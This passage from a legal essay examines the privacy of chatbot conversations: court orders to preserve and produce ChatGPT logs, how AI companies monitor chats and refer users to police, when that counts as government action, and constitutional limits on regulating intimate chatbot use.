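Prosecutors could try to distinguish *Maher* because Google said only that it "may" review content, whereas OpenAI says it does monitor content. That distinction seems weak, since Google's software had scanned Maher's file. The better reading of *Maher* is that users who let a company look for misuse are not also letting the police look for evidence. But the court was interpreting Google's terms, and a provider could write broader ones.

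### The copyright litigation over ChatGPT logs

Judges have considered ChatGPT users' privacy at greatest length in the copyright suits that *The New York Times*, other newspapers and authors brought against OpenAI. The newspapers want users' conversations as evidence of what ChatGPT produces, although the users are not parties to the suits.

#### The order to preserve deleted chats

In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT's output, including chats that users had deleted. The newspapers suing OpenAI had argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls were likely to delete the evidence. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) quotes him calling the newspapers' claim a "permissible inference" about some users. He also suggested that OpenAI's user agreement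 allowed it to keep data for legal proceedings, according to beSpacific's *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court*.

A user named Hunt tried to intervene, arguing that the order could create a nationwide mass surveillance program. *Judge denies creating “mass surveillance program” harming all ChatGPT users* quotes Judge Wang's reply: "The judiciary is not a law enforcement agency." She regarded the users' constitutional and contractual rights as a side issue in a copyright case and did not decide whether the order violated them.

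Wang was right that preserving a chat is different from giving it to the police. But investigators can request preserved chats that might otherwise no longer exist. The court later scaled back the order, although data OpenAI had already preserved remained available for the lawsuits, as Suarez and Mieczkowski note.

#### The production of 20 million logs

The newspapers first asked for 1.4 billion logs, according to the law firm Anderson Kill, and later for 120 million. OpenAI offered a sample of 20 million with identifying details removed, and the newspapers accepted. In October 2025, OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample and hand over only conversations involving the plaintiffs' works.

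OpenAI argued that 99.99% of the transcripts were irrelevant. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* quotes OpenAI's comparison with email: "No court would require Google to hand over millions of irrelevant Gmail messages." In a later brief, OpenAI (2025) said production would affect the privacy rights of millions of users.

On November 7, 2025, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the full sample anyway. Even logs in which ChatGPT did not copy an article could help show whether it competes with newspapers, which matters to OpenAI's fair use defense. Wang also cited a California case in which a judge had ordered Anthropic to give music publishers a sample of five million records.

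Stein affirmed the order in January 2026. He thought three safeguards gave users enough protection: the reduction to 20 million logs, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting who could see the material. OpenAI had cited a case about wiretapped phone calls, but Stein replied that ChatGPT users, unlike people whose calls are secretly recorded, "voluntarily submitted their communications." MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026) quotes his conclusion that Wang had "adequately balanced" privacy against relevance.

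Prosecutors can quote the sentence about voluntary submission, but the rest of the ruling does not fit a criminal investigation, because all three of Stein's safeguards would be missing or much weaker. Investigators usually want one identified person's conversations, so they have no reason to take a random sample or remove the name. They also plan to use the conversations against the person who wrote them.

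Even in the copyright case, the safeguards are imperfect. Removing names and email addresses does little to hide the identity of someone who has described an unusual illness, a small town and a spouse's job in the same conversation. Anderson Kill notes that it is unclear how well OpenAI's process works. But the sample excludes deleted and temporary chats, and eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs* reports that the court allowed for an "attorneys' eyes only" restriction.

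Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs. The newspapers have also asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting conversations it should have kept (Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*). A provider that keeps chats to avoid such penalties faces complaints from users.

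### Chats that a court ordered released to the public

In February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Survivors and the provincial government sued OpenAI in California for negligence. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations made public (The Canadian Press, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026).

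Corley let the parties withhold passages with advice on making weapons. She refused to redact sexual content, because a central issue was how ChatGPT had responded to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health problems. She also noted that no person or institution in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. That left OpenAI to argue for secrecy, and it had an obvious interest of its own in keeping the logs sealed.

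OpenAI also invoked the Stored Communications Act, but Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Although this finding does not establish that chatbots fall outside the Act, prosecutors and civil litigants will now cite it when a provider relies on the Act to withhold chats.

### Users' suits against OpenAI

Some users have sued over disclosures that did not involve the government. One claims that OpenAI wrongly disclosed her queries to Meta and Google. In August 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge in Southern California to dismiss her case, arguing that she had accepted terms warning that prompts "may be disclosed to third parties," according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026).

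That argument may be a sound defense to her claims, but a prosecutor can quote it against users facing a warrantless demand for their chat logs. OpenAI compared chat logs to Gmail messages when newspapers wanted them, but emphasized its users' consent to disclosure when one of them sued. A court that follows *Maher* should answer that users who agree to disclosure to some companies do not give up their privacy against the police.

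In another proposed class action, two users allege that "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*). The allegation could help either side in a Fourth Amendment case. If many people outside OpenAI read chats, those chats are harder to call confidential. But if OpenAI misled users about this, as the plaintiffs claim, the government can hardly argue that those users knowingly accepted the risk.

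### Whether the provider resembles Griswold's clinic

A chatbot is comparable to the clinic in *Griswold* as a source of intimate advice, but much less so on confidentiality. Unlike a doctor, OpenAI may use a conversation to improve a product it sells to other people, and it uses personal data to select advertisements for users on its Free and Go plans. It also decides for itself whether to report what it reads. If a clinic had told patients it did the same, fewer would have come, or at least they would have been less candid.

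*Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001) is a better precedent for the user. A public hospital in South Carolina had tested pregnant patients' urine for cocaine and given positive results to the police. The Supreme Court held that these were unreasonable searches unless the patients had consented. It reasoned that a typical hospital patient expects test results to stay with medical staff unless she agrees otherwise. Like the clinic's patients, these women had shared something intimate to get help, but their dispute was about evidence. However, the case involved a hospital, not a technology company, and the hospital was part of the government.

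A provider's commercial use of a conversation should weaken the user's claim to privacy only to the extent that it resembles what the government wants to do with the conversation. Training a model on a question about contraception does not reveal to a detective who asked it. Reporting certain conversations is more like what the government wants to do, and a user who has read the provider's promise to report them can less reasonably expect them to remain private.

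### Proposals for an AI privilege

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, argued in 2025 that talking to an AI should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor. Legislatures could do this by creating a privilege. A privilege would protect users more than the Fourth Amendment does, because it could keep a conversation out of evidence even if the government had a valid warrant.

The best support for the idea comes from *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), in which the Supreme Court recognized a privilege for conversations with psychotherapists, including licensed social workers. The Court reasoned that therapy depends on trust and that patients would say less if they feared disclosure. It also thought the privilege would deprive courts of little evidence, since much of that evidence would never exist without it. Someone who tells a chatbot about suicidal thoughts may need the same assurance, particularly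 if they cannot afford a therapist.

Opponents reply that users don't have the kind of relationship with a chatbot that privileges exist to protect. The law professor Ira Robbins, whom Rakoff quotes, argues that every recognized privilege requires "a trusting human relationship." Trust alone has never been enough to create a privilege. Justice Scalia pointed out in his *Jaffee* dissent that people get valuable advice from their mothers, yet no privilege covers it.

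The reasoning about lost evidence is also less convincing for chatbots than for therapy. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots without a privilege, so a new one would exclude a great deal of evidence that now exists. A privilege could also protect the companies. OpenAI has cited users' privacy against newspapers and shooting victims who were suing it, and a privilege would strengthen that argument for providers unless it belonged only to the user.

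A narrower privilege is easier to defend. It could cover requests for medical, psychological or legal help, with exceptions for planned crimes and for suits over harm the chatbot caused. Judges would still need a way to separate those requests from the rest of a log. Courts could protect some requests for legal help without a statute. Rakoff suggested that Claude might arguably have counted as a lawyer's agent if Heppner's lawyers had directed him to use it.

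No AI privilege appears to have become law, and most chatbot bills have other aims. Zweifel-Keegan notes in *A view from DC* that dozens of state bills address chatbot safety but fewer contain specific privacy rules. The same is true of federal proposals such as the SAFE BOTS Act and the GUARD Act, which focus on minors. The People-First Chatbot Bill, a model text from the Consumer Federation of America, is an exception. It covers the sale and sharing of chat logs, including government access to them, and advertising based on what a chatbot infers about its users.

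A clear statutory warrant requirement would help most users more than a privilege would. It would protect ordinary conversations as well as confessions, and a company could not remove the protection by rewriting its terms. A judge could require a warrant without first deciding whether a chatbot is like a therapist.

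## When a company's safety monitoring counts as government action

Most of what providers send to the police comes from their own safety monitoring. The Constitution limits that monitoring only if it counts as state action, meaning conduct attributable to the government. If a provider reads a user's conversation and calls the police, the user therefore has to show, to challenge this under the Constitution, either that the company was acting on the government's behalf or that the police read more than the company did.

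### How providers monitor conversations

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process with five stages:

1. Software scans what users write and how they behave. It includes classifiers, which are programs trained to sort content into categories, and hash matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal images.
2. Trained employees read the flagged material, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time.
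3. The reviewers dismiss the flag, escalate it or find a violation. If the violation is serious enough for a ban, OpenAI tries to close the account immediately and stop the user from opening another. The user can appeal.
4. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, OpenAI investigates further and rates the risk using structured criteria.
5. OpenAI notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others."

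OpenAI can refer a user to the police even if the user has not named a target, a weapon or a time. In cases of self-harm, ChatGPT directs the user to crisis services, and the company may alert a teenager's parents if they have linked their accounts. According to CADE's *ChatGPT safety checks may trigger police action*, OpenAI does not automatically refer these cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy.

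Anthropic gives more figures but less detail about its threshold. Its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and the company reversed 42,000 bans. Readers can infer little from these figures about mistaken police referrals, because they cover every kind of violation, including use from unsupported countries. Brinsa complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic's policies explain what the company may do but not who decides to call the police or by what standard.

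OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. That is more than the number of government requests for content it received in the first half of the year. OpenAI did not give an earlier figure for referrals, so outsiders cannot tell whether they are rising.

### Two cases and the government response

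In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who carried out the Tumbler Ridge shooting the following February. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company banned the account but did not find the "credible and imminent planning" it required for a referral. About a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by the law firm Edelson that relays *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting. Van Rootselaar also had a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public.

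Canadian ministers met OpenAI two weeks after the shooting. At their request, the company agreed to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police. It also promised to keep strengthening its referral criteria and to review the thresholds its software uses to flag violence. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already loosened its criteria months earlier and would now refer an account like Van Rootselaar's.

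In April 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI after prosecutors reviewed chat logs connected with a shooting at Florida State University. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

Anthropic did alert the police in a Florida case that autumn. A woman in Bonita Springs told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and later that she had a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, an employee read them and the company informed the police. Deputies arrested her on a felony charge of making a written threat. Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, quotes the sheriff as saying that she had used Claude like a "diary." The referral is easy to defend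 because the message she allegedly wrote was a specific threat against identifiable people. But if the sheriff's account is accurate, she was charged with making a threat in a place she regarded as private.

### Why a company acting alone does not violate the Constitution

In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), a company's representatives broke into a dismissed executive's office safes and took his private papers, some of which ended up with the Justice Department. The Supreme Court let prosecutors keep them. It held that the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, which had played no part in the theft. If the government may use papers that private parties stole, it may also use a conversation that a provider had permission to read.

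The right in *Griswold* also applies only against the government, because the case concerned a criminal law that a state had enforced. A provider does not violate that right by closing an account because of sexual conversations or by reporting them to the police, just as a pharmacist does not violate it by declining to stock contraceptives.

### When the government compels or encourages a search

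The leading case on when a private search counts as government action is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). Federal regulations required railroads to take blood and urine samples from crews after serious accidents, but only permitted them to test employees who had broken certain safety rules. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment applied to both kinds of test.

The required tests clearly counted as government action because the railroads had no choice. The optional tests also counted because the government had done more than allow them. Its rules overrode state laws and union contracts that might have prevented testing, and barred railroads from bargaining away their power to test. Employees who refused had to leave their posts. The government was also entitled to some of the results, and the Court thought the government had made plain "its desire to share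 the fruits of such intrusions."

But the railroad workers still lost. The Court found the tests reasonable without a warrant or individual suspicion because they were meant to prevent accidents, not to prosecute employees. A chatbot user who proves that monitoring is state action would still have to prove that it is unreasonable.

Prosecutors can also pressure a company without a rule. In *United States v. Stein* (2008), the accounting firm KPMG, which feared indictment, had stopped paying its employees' legal fees. The Second Circuit attributed that decision to the government because prosecutors had made clear they would consider such payments when deciding whether to charge the firm. *Stein* concerned the right to counsel, but its reasoning could apply to a provider under criminal investigation. If Florida prosecutors offered OpenAI leniency in return for more reports about users, those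 users would have a serious argument that the reports were government action.

A general threat of liability is probably not enough to turn a company's monitoring into government action. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users claimed that federal officials had pressured platforms into restricting their posts. The Supreme Court held that they lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts and had begun doing so before the officials intervened. OpenAI was likewise scanning for violence before the Florida investigation. A user would need evidence that officials had changed what the company looked for or reported.

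### Child-abuse reporting as a model

Section 2258A of the federal criminal code requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they know of it. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first failure. But the section states that it does not require providers to monitor users or search for such material.

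That disclaimer protects prosecutions as well as privacy. If Congress ordered companies to scan every account, the scanning would be a government search under *Skinner*. Defendants could then argue that the government had searched millions of people without a warrant or any reason to suspect them, and ask courts to exclude the evidence.

Appeals courts have consistently held that the reporting duty does not by itself turn a provider into a government agent. Many of them ask whether the government knew of and acquiesced in the search, and whether the company meant to help the police or serve its own purposes. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit found that Yahoo and Facebook had investigated a user for their own business reasons, although they reported what they found. Companies nearly always have such reasons, since advertisers and customers don't want to share a service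 with child abusers.

Section 2258A uses the Stored Communications Act's definitions of a covered service. If courts decide that that Act doesn't cover chatbots, the federal duty to report may not apply to them either, although OpenAI and Anthropic could continue to report voluntarily.

The organization that receives the reports may be a government entity even when the companies that send them are not. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software matched one of four images attached to an email and sent the whole message to the National Center, where an analyst opened the email and all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then a judge on the Tenth Circuit, wrote that the center was a government entity because Congress had given it law enforcement duties and powers that private citizens lack. He added that even if the center were private, it had acted as the government's agent. The defendant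 still lost in the end, under the good-faith exception.

### When the police read more than the company did

Ackerman also relied on the private search doctrine, under which the government may repeat a search that a private party has already made but may not exceed it. The doctrine comes largely from *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984). Federal Express employees opened a damaged package, cut into a tube inside it and found bags of white powder. They put the bags back and called federal drug agents. The Supreme Court held that an agent who took the bags out again had not conducted a new search, because the employees' examination had destroyed the owner's privacy in them. The agent also tested the powder, which went beyond what the employees had done, but the Court allowed the test because it could reveal only whether the powder was cocaine.

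#### The disagreement over flagged files

Appeals courts disagree about whether a police officer needs a warrant to open a file that software has flagged but no person has yet opened. The Fifth Circuit, in *United States v. Reddick* (2018), and the Sixth Circuit, in a 2020 case, allowed officers to open files without a warrant. The Sixth Circuit reasoned that a hash match makes it virtually certain that the file is the same as one an employee has already seen.

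The Ninth Circuit disagreed in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), in which Google had reported four images that none of its employees had opened. An officer who viewed them learned what they showed, while Google's report gave only a general category. The Second Circuit took a similar view in *Maher*. These courts have the better argument, because knowing that a file is probably contraband is different from looking at it, and police who are that certain can easily get a warrant.

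The distinction matters more as companies rely on software that looks for new material. In the first half of 2026, 12,614 of Anthropic's reports to the National Center came from hash matching and 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for uncatalogued images. The Sixth Circuit's reasoning does not cover the classifier's findings unless an employee has looked at them.

#### What this means for a conversation

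A violence classifier estimates whether a conversation is dangerous without matching it to anything a person has already read. If a provider sent flagged chats to the police without anyone at the company reading them, even the Fifth and Sixth Circuits would have little basis for letting officers open them without a warrant, assuming users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chats.

OpenAI and Anthropic avoid this problem because employees review conversations before the companies refer them. Human review reduces mistaken reports, but it lets strangers read the user's words. It also weakens the user's legal protection, because *Jacobsen* lets police read the passages an employee has already read.

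How much an employee read could therefore decide a case. In the Palm Beach County prosecution of Darren Zhou, OpenAI gave the FBI two months of his messages, and a deputy later went through them, according to The Daily Wire. If an OpenAI reviewer had already read all of them, the deputy repeated a private search, but if the reviewer had read only the worst ones, the deputy arguably needed a warrant for the rest. Zhou pleaded guilty, so his case is unlikely to resolve this question. A careful provider would record which messages its employees read and send only those to law enforcement.

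### The hospital in Ferguson

The public hospital in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* worked much more closely with the police than any chatbot provider is known to. Prosecutors and police helped write its policy for testing pregnant patients for cocaine. The policy described how to preserve samples as evidence and listed the charges a patient might face at each stage of pregnancy. Women who tested positive could usually avoid prosecution by entering treatment.

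South Carolina argued that the tests were like those in *Skinner* because the hospital ultimately wanted to get patients into treatment. The Supreme Court replied that the immediate purpose was "to generate evidence for law enforcement purposes," and that the hospital planned to use the threat of arrest to get patients into treatment. A benevolent aim therefore does not excuse a search designed to produce evidence for the police.

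The hospital in *Ferguson* belonged to the state, so nobody had to prove that its staff were government actors, but a user of a private chatbot would have to prove that the company was one. If the user succeeded, the government could not use safety to justify monitoring that police directed, under *Ferguson*. The Court distinguished the hospital's testing for prosecutors from evidence that staff come across during ordinary treatment, which they may have a duty to report. A company that scans for threats to enforce its own rules falls between the two, because it searches deliberately but not on behalf of prosecutors.

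### Applying the rules to chatbot monitoring

#### Voluntary scanning and referral

Current scanning by OpenAI and Anthropic is most likely private action. Both companies have their own reasons to look for violent users, such as avoiding lawsuits, protecting their reputations and keeping the public safe. They do not become agents of the police just because the police benefit.

A company's monitoring would count as government action if officials chose the topics that the software flags, supplied lists of users to watch or made a contract depend on the number of referrals. Lesser cooperation is harder to classify. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced a new detection tool and support for law enforcement investigators. Training or equipping investigators probably does not turn the company's scanning into a government search, but a defense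 lawyer would reasonably ask what the investigators provided in return.

#### Emergency disclosure

Section 2702 of the Stored Communications Act allows a provider to give the government the contents of communications if the provider believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. The exception covers only communications relating to the emergency. Because it permits disclosure but does not require it, a company's decision to report a user on its own initiative looks like private action under *Skinner*.

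The exception doesn't fit every referral. In August 2026, a Claude user wrote on a Friday that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police the next Tuesday, Brinsa reports. The user said he had been joking, and police had not arrested him by early September. A four-day gap makes it harder for a company to argue that a disclosure could not wait, although the reviewers may not have seen the message until Tuesday. Common Dreams reports that Anthropic did not give police the transcripts. Even a spoken summary would count as disclosing contents under the Act, because contents include the "substance" of a communication. A summary also leaves police unable to judge the user's tone.

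Anthropic requires legal process for government requests but makes an exception for emergencies involving imminent death or physical harm. When police ask for the data, the disclosure looks less like a private act, and the government should have to show that the emergency was real. Providers can refuse such requests, as OpenAI usually did in late 2025.

California's Electronic Communications Privacy Act, passed in 2015, covers state and local agencies but not the FBI. A covered agency that receives communications a provider has volunteered must generally destroy them within 90 days. It may keep them with the user's consent or a court's permission, or if it reasonably believes they relate to child abuse material.

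#### Self-harm protocols

New York and California now require some monitoring. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm and to respond, including by referring the user to crisis services. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide and self-harm, and to refer users at risk to crisis services. From July 2027, operators must also report to the state how many crisis referrals they made, without including personal information about users.

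Under *Skinner*, detection that New York requires is probably state action, because companies cannot legally refuse to do it. State action alone does not make the detection an unreasonable search. Software scans a message it was going to process anyway and shows the user a telephone number, and no official learns who wrote the message. If a court called this a search, the court would probably uphold it because its purpose, like that of the tests in *Skinner*, is to prevent injury.

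The danger is that results from legally required self-harm monitoring could be used to prosecute users. Suppose a provider builds a self-harm detector to comply with New York's law and sends its results to the police, who arrest a user for possessing drugs mentioned in a suicidal message. The state would have compelled the search that produced the evidence, and the case would begin to resemble *Ferguson*. Legislatures could avoid the problem by forbidding the use of results from mandated self-harm detectors in prosecutions.

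#### The White House accord

In September 2026, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls on advanced models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether the models behave as intended. Those terms don't include monitoring or reporting users.

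A company might read more conversations to control cybersecurity and biological risks, but it would be choosing that method itself. The accord is also voluntary, although President Trump called it morally binding. The accord would therefore be weak evidence that a particular scan was government action. A later law or contract requiring companies to report dangerous users would be much stronger evidence.

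### Arguments for and against monitoring

The case for monitoring is that some users announce real plans. Zhou described violence to the chatbot and was also threatening his former girlfriend outside it. In Tumbler Ridge, a referral would have given police about eight months to investigate, though nobody can know whether they would have prevented the shooting. Even psychotherapists do not promise complete secrecy, and it seems odd to demand more from a chatbot company. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's supreme court held that therapists must use reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens.

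Any system of this kind has difficulty at scale because very few users are dangerous. Suppose a service has 500 million users and 500 of them are planning an attack. Software that catches 90% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else would flag 450 attackers and about 500,000 harmless people. About one flagged user in 1,100 would be planning an attack. Human reviewers can remove most of the mistakes, but they have to read many private conversations to do it, and they can misread fiction, anger or a joke.

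Privacy advocates also worry about people who have good reasons to discuss violence. Futurism quotes the public defender Stephen Hardwick, who warned that reports to police could be a problem for criminal defense lawyers because they often write about crimes. Someone with unwanted violent thoughts may avoid the one place where they felt able to describe them. A visit from armed officers can be dangerous even when the report is wrong.

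Companies seem justified in reporting specific, credible threats after human review, but how well they do this is largely unknown. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* notes that the criteria, volumes and error rates are almost entirely hidden from the public. OpenAI will publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026). The most useful figure would be the share of referrals in which police found a real threat.

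### California's right against private companies

California's constitution protects privacy against companies as well as the government. Voters added the right in 1972. In the ballot argument, supporters described privacy as essential to the rights guaranteed by the same five amendments Justice Douglas listed in *Griswold*. They also promised that the measure would stop both businesses and the government from "collecting and stockpiling unnecessary information about us."

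In *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (1994), student athletes at Stanford objected to drug tests that required them to urinate in front of a monitor. California's supreme court held that they could sue the association even though it was private. A person bringing such a claim must show three things:

1. A legally protected privacy interest, which may concern either sensitive information or personal decisions.
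2. A reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances.
3. A serious invasion of that privacy, amounting to "an egregious breach of the social norms" behind the right.

The defendant can still win by showing that a legitimate interest justified the invasion, and the person suing can answer that a less intrusive method would have worked. The athletes lost because they had reduced expectations of privacy and the association had good reasons to test them.

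A chatbot user could easily meet the first requirement, since intimate conversations contain the kind of information the right protects. The second is harder to meet when the provider has announced that it monitors chats, although the user might reply that people who see a general warning do not expect an employee to read about their marriage. A software scan that flags nothing would rarely be a serious invasion. Reading a suspected threat is more intrusive, but preventing violence is a strong justification for it. A user would have the strongest claim against a company that let employees browse intimate chats without a safety reason, or sent police a user's entire history when a few messages would have been enough.

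Someone who won such a case could get damages or a court order against the company, but probably could not keep the conversation out of a criminal trial. In 1982, California's voters largely barred state courts from excluding relevant evidence unless the federal Constitution requires it, so a defendant would again have to show that the search counted as government action.

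## Whether the state may forbid or police intimate chatbot use

The Connecticut law in *Griswold* criminalized a private act, and a state could try to criminalize sexual or romantic conversations with a chatbot. No state appears to punish adults merely for having these conversations, but legislatures have begun to restrict the companies that offer such chatbots, mainly to protect minors. The closest precedents concern obscene films, same-sex intimacy and sex toys.

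### Obscene material at home

Police searching Robert Stanley's house in Georgia for evidence of gambling found three reels of obscene film. He received a one-year prison sentence for possessing them, as Gillman, Graber and Whittington recount in *American Constitutionalism*. The First Amendment generally does not protect obscenity, a narrow legal category of material that appeals to a prurient interest in sex, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way and lacks serious value.

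In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed a man's conviction for possessing obscene films at home. Justice Thurgood Marshall wrote that the government has "no business telling a man, sitting alone in his own house," which books to read or films to watch. He cited *Griswold* for the right to be free from unwanted government intrusions on privacy. The Court rejected Georgia's arguments that obscene films might lead to antisocial conduct and that the state could not control distribution without also banning possession.

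Three justices would have ruled for Stanley only because the officers' warrant did not cover the films. The majority ruled more broadly that his possession could not be a crime, even if a warrant had covered the films. That ground is more useful to someone whose intimate chats turn up in a lawful search.

The Court soon confined *Stanley* to the home. In *United States v. Reidel* (1971), it held that the right to possess obscene material does not include a right to sell it, even to willing adults. Two years later, in *United States v. 12 200-Foot Reels of Super 8mm. Film*, it refused to protect importing such material for private use. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), it let states punish people for possessing sexual images of real children, even in their own homes, because Ohio sought to protect the children, not to control viewers' minds.

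These limits are a problem for users of hosted chatbots, which run on a company's servers and send their replies to the user, often across state lines. If a reply is obscene, sending it looks like the selling and shipping that *Stanley* does not cover. The log may also never be in the user's home, except on a screen.

Most sexual conversation is not obscene, however, so adults do not need *Stanley* to protect it. In *Sable Communications v. FCC* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld a federal ban on obscene recorded phone-sex messages but struck down a ban on merely indecent ones. Those messages were commercial and came over a wire from a company's equipment, much as a chatbot's replies do.

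### United States v. Anderegg

In October 2023, Meta reported that an Instagram user had apparently sent AI-generated sexual images of children to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer. They allege that he made hundreds of such images by running Stable Diffusion, an image generator, on his own laptop. Prosecutors charged him with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images and with sending them to a minor. They concede that the images do not depict a real child.

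A federal judge in Wisconsin relied on *Stanley* to dismiss the possession charge but let the other three charges go forward. The government appealed, and the Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* on August 25, 2026.

The government first argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer had crossed state lines and he had downloaded the software from the internet. The court replied that Stanley's film reels had almost certainly crossed state lines too. The government had also conceded at oral argument that the charge rested only on what Anderegg kept at home.

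The government then argued that such images help abusers groom children, make abuse seem normal, sustain the market for real images and make it harder to prove that a real child was involved. The Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), which struck down a ban on computer-generated images that were not necessarily obscene. The Seventh Circuit admitted to "some misgivings" about applying a decision that predates modern image generators, but considered itself bound.

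Two of the three judges added that lower courts would benefit from new guidance from the Supreme Court. Calvert (2026) also argues that the Court needs to clarify the law, in *Modifying an Obscenity Law Exception Is a Must in the Age of GenAI*. The Court does not appear to have taken up the question by early December 2026.

*Anderegg* establishes, at least in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, that *Stanley* can protect AI-generated material. But the court did not recognize a right to generate obscene material, since the production charge survived even though Anderegg allegedly made the images on his own laptop. A person who prompts a chatbot for an obscene story is at least arguably producing it. Anderegg also ran the software himself, so the court did not have to consider a company that creates the material on its servers and delivers it.

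### Lawrence and the sale of sexual devices

*Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) extended constitutional protection to sexual intimacy unrelated to procreation. Justice Kennedy's opinion for the Supreme Court began its analysis with *Griswold*. The Court overruled a 1986 decision that had let states criminalize sodomy, and held that a majority's moral disapproval does not justify punishing what consenting adults do in private. Kennedy noted that the case did not involve minors, people who might be injured or coerced, public conduct or prostitution.

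He did not say whether the right was fundamental, or whether it covered products people use in private. Two federal appeals courts then disagreed about whether states could ban the sale of sex toys. These cases are the closest analogy to a restriction on intimate chatbots, because they also concern a commercial product that people use alone or with a partner.

#### The Texas ban

Texas made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in jail, to sell, advertise, lend or give away a device designed mainly to stimulate the genitals, but did not forbid using one. A company with four stores and a mail-order business challenged the law. The Fifth Circuit struck it down by two votes to one in *Reliable Consultants v. Abbott* (2008), usually cited as *Reliable Consultants v. Earle*.

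The majority described the right as freedom to engage in private intimate conduct of one's choosing. Relying on *Griswold* and *Carey*, it reasoned that people who cannot legally buy a device cannot easily exercise that right. Texas defended the law mainly on moral grounds, which the court thought *Lawrence* had ruled out. Texas also warned that a ruling for the companies would protect the commercial sale of sex. The majority answered that the same argument would make selling contraceptives a sale of sex.

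Judge Rhesa Barksdale dissented, arguing that selling something in a store is public and commercial, whatever the buyer later does with it. The full Fifth Circuit declined to rehear the case, though a dissenting judge called the ruling an "unwarranted extension" of *Lawrence*.

#### The Alabama ban

Alabama's milder law banned selling the devices but let residents use them, give them away or buy them in another state. A trial judge struck it down after finding a fundamental right to "sexual privacy" in American history. The Eleventh Circuit reversed in *Williams v. Attorney General of Alabama* (2004), using the history test from *Glucksberg*.

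The appeals court agreed with the challengers on one point, that a court defining the right should treat a limit on buying something as a limit on using it. It therefore asked whether there was a deeply rooted right to use sexual devices, and found none. The trial judge had relied on the scarcity of old laws against them. The appeals court objected that the absence of a ban does not prove a right, since by that reasoning people would once have had a right to smoke and pollute. It also pointed to the Comstock laws, nineteenth-century statutes against trade in "immoral" articles.

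The remaining question was whether Alabama had any rational basis for its law. In *Williams v. Morgan* (2007), the Eleventh Circuit held that public morality was enough. The court read *Lawrence* as ruling out moral justifications only for laws against conduct that is both private and non-commercial. It considered selling a device "an inherently public activity," even at a party in someone's living room.

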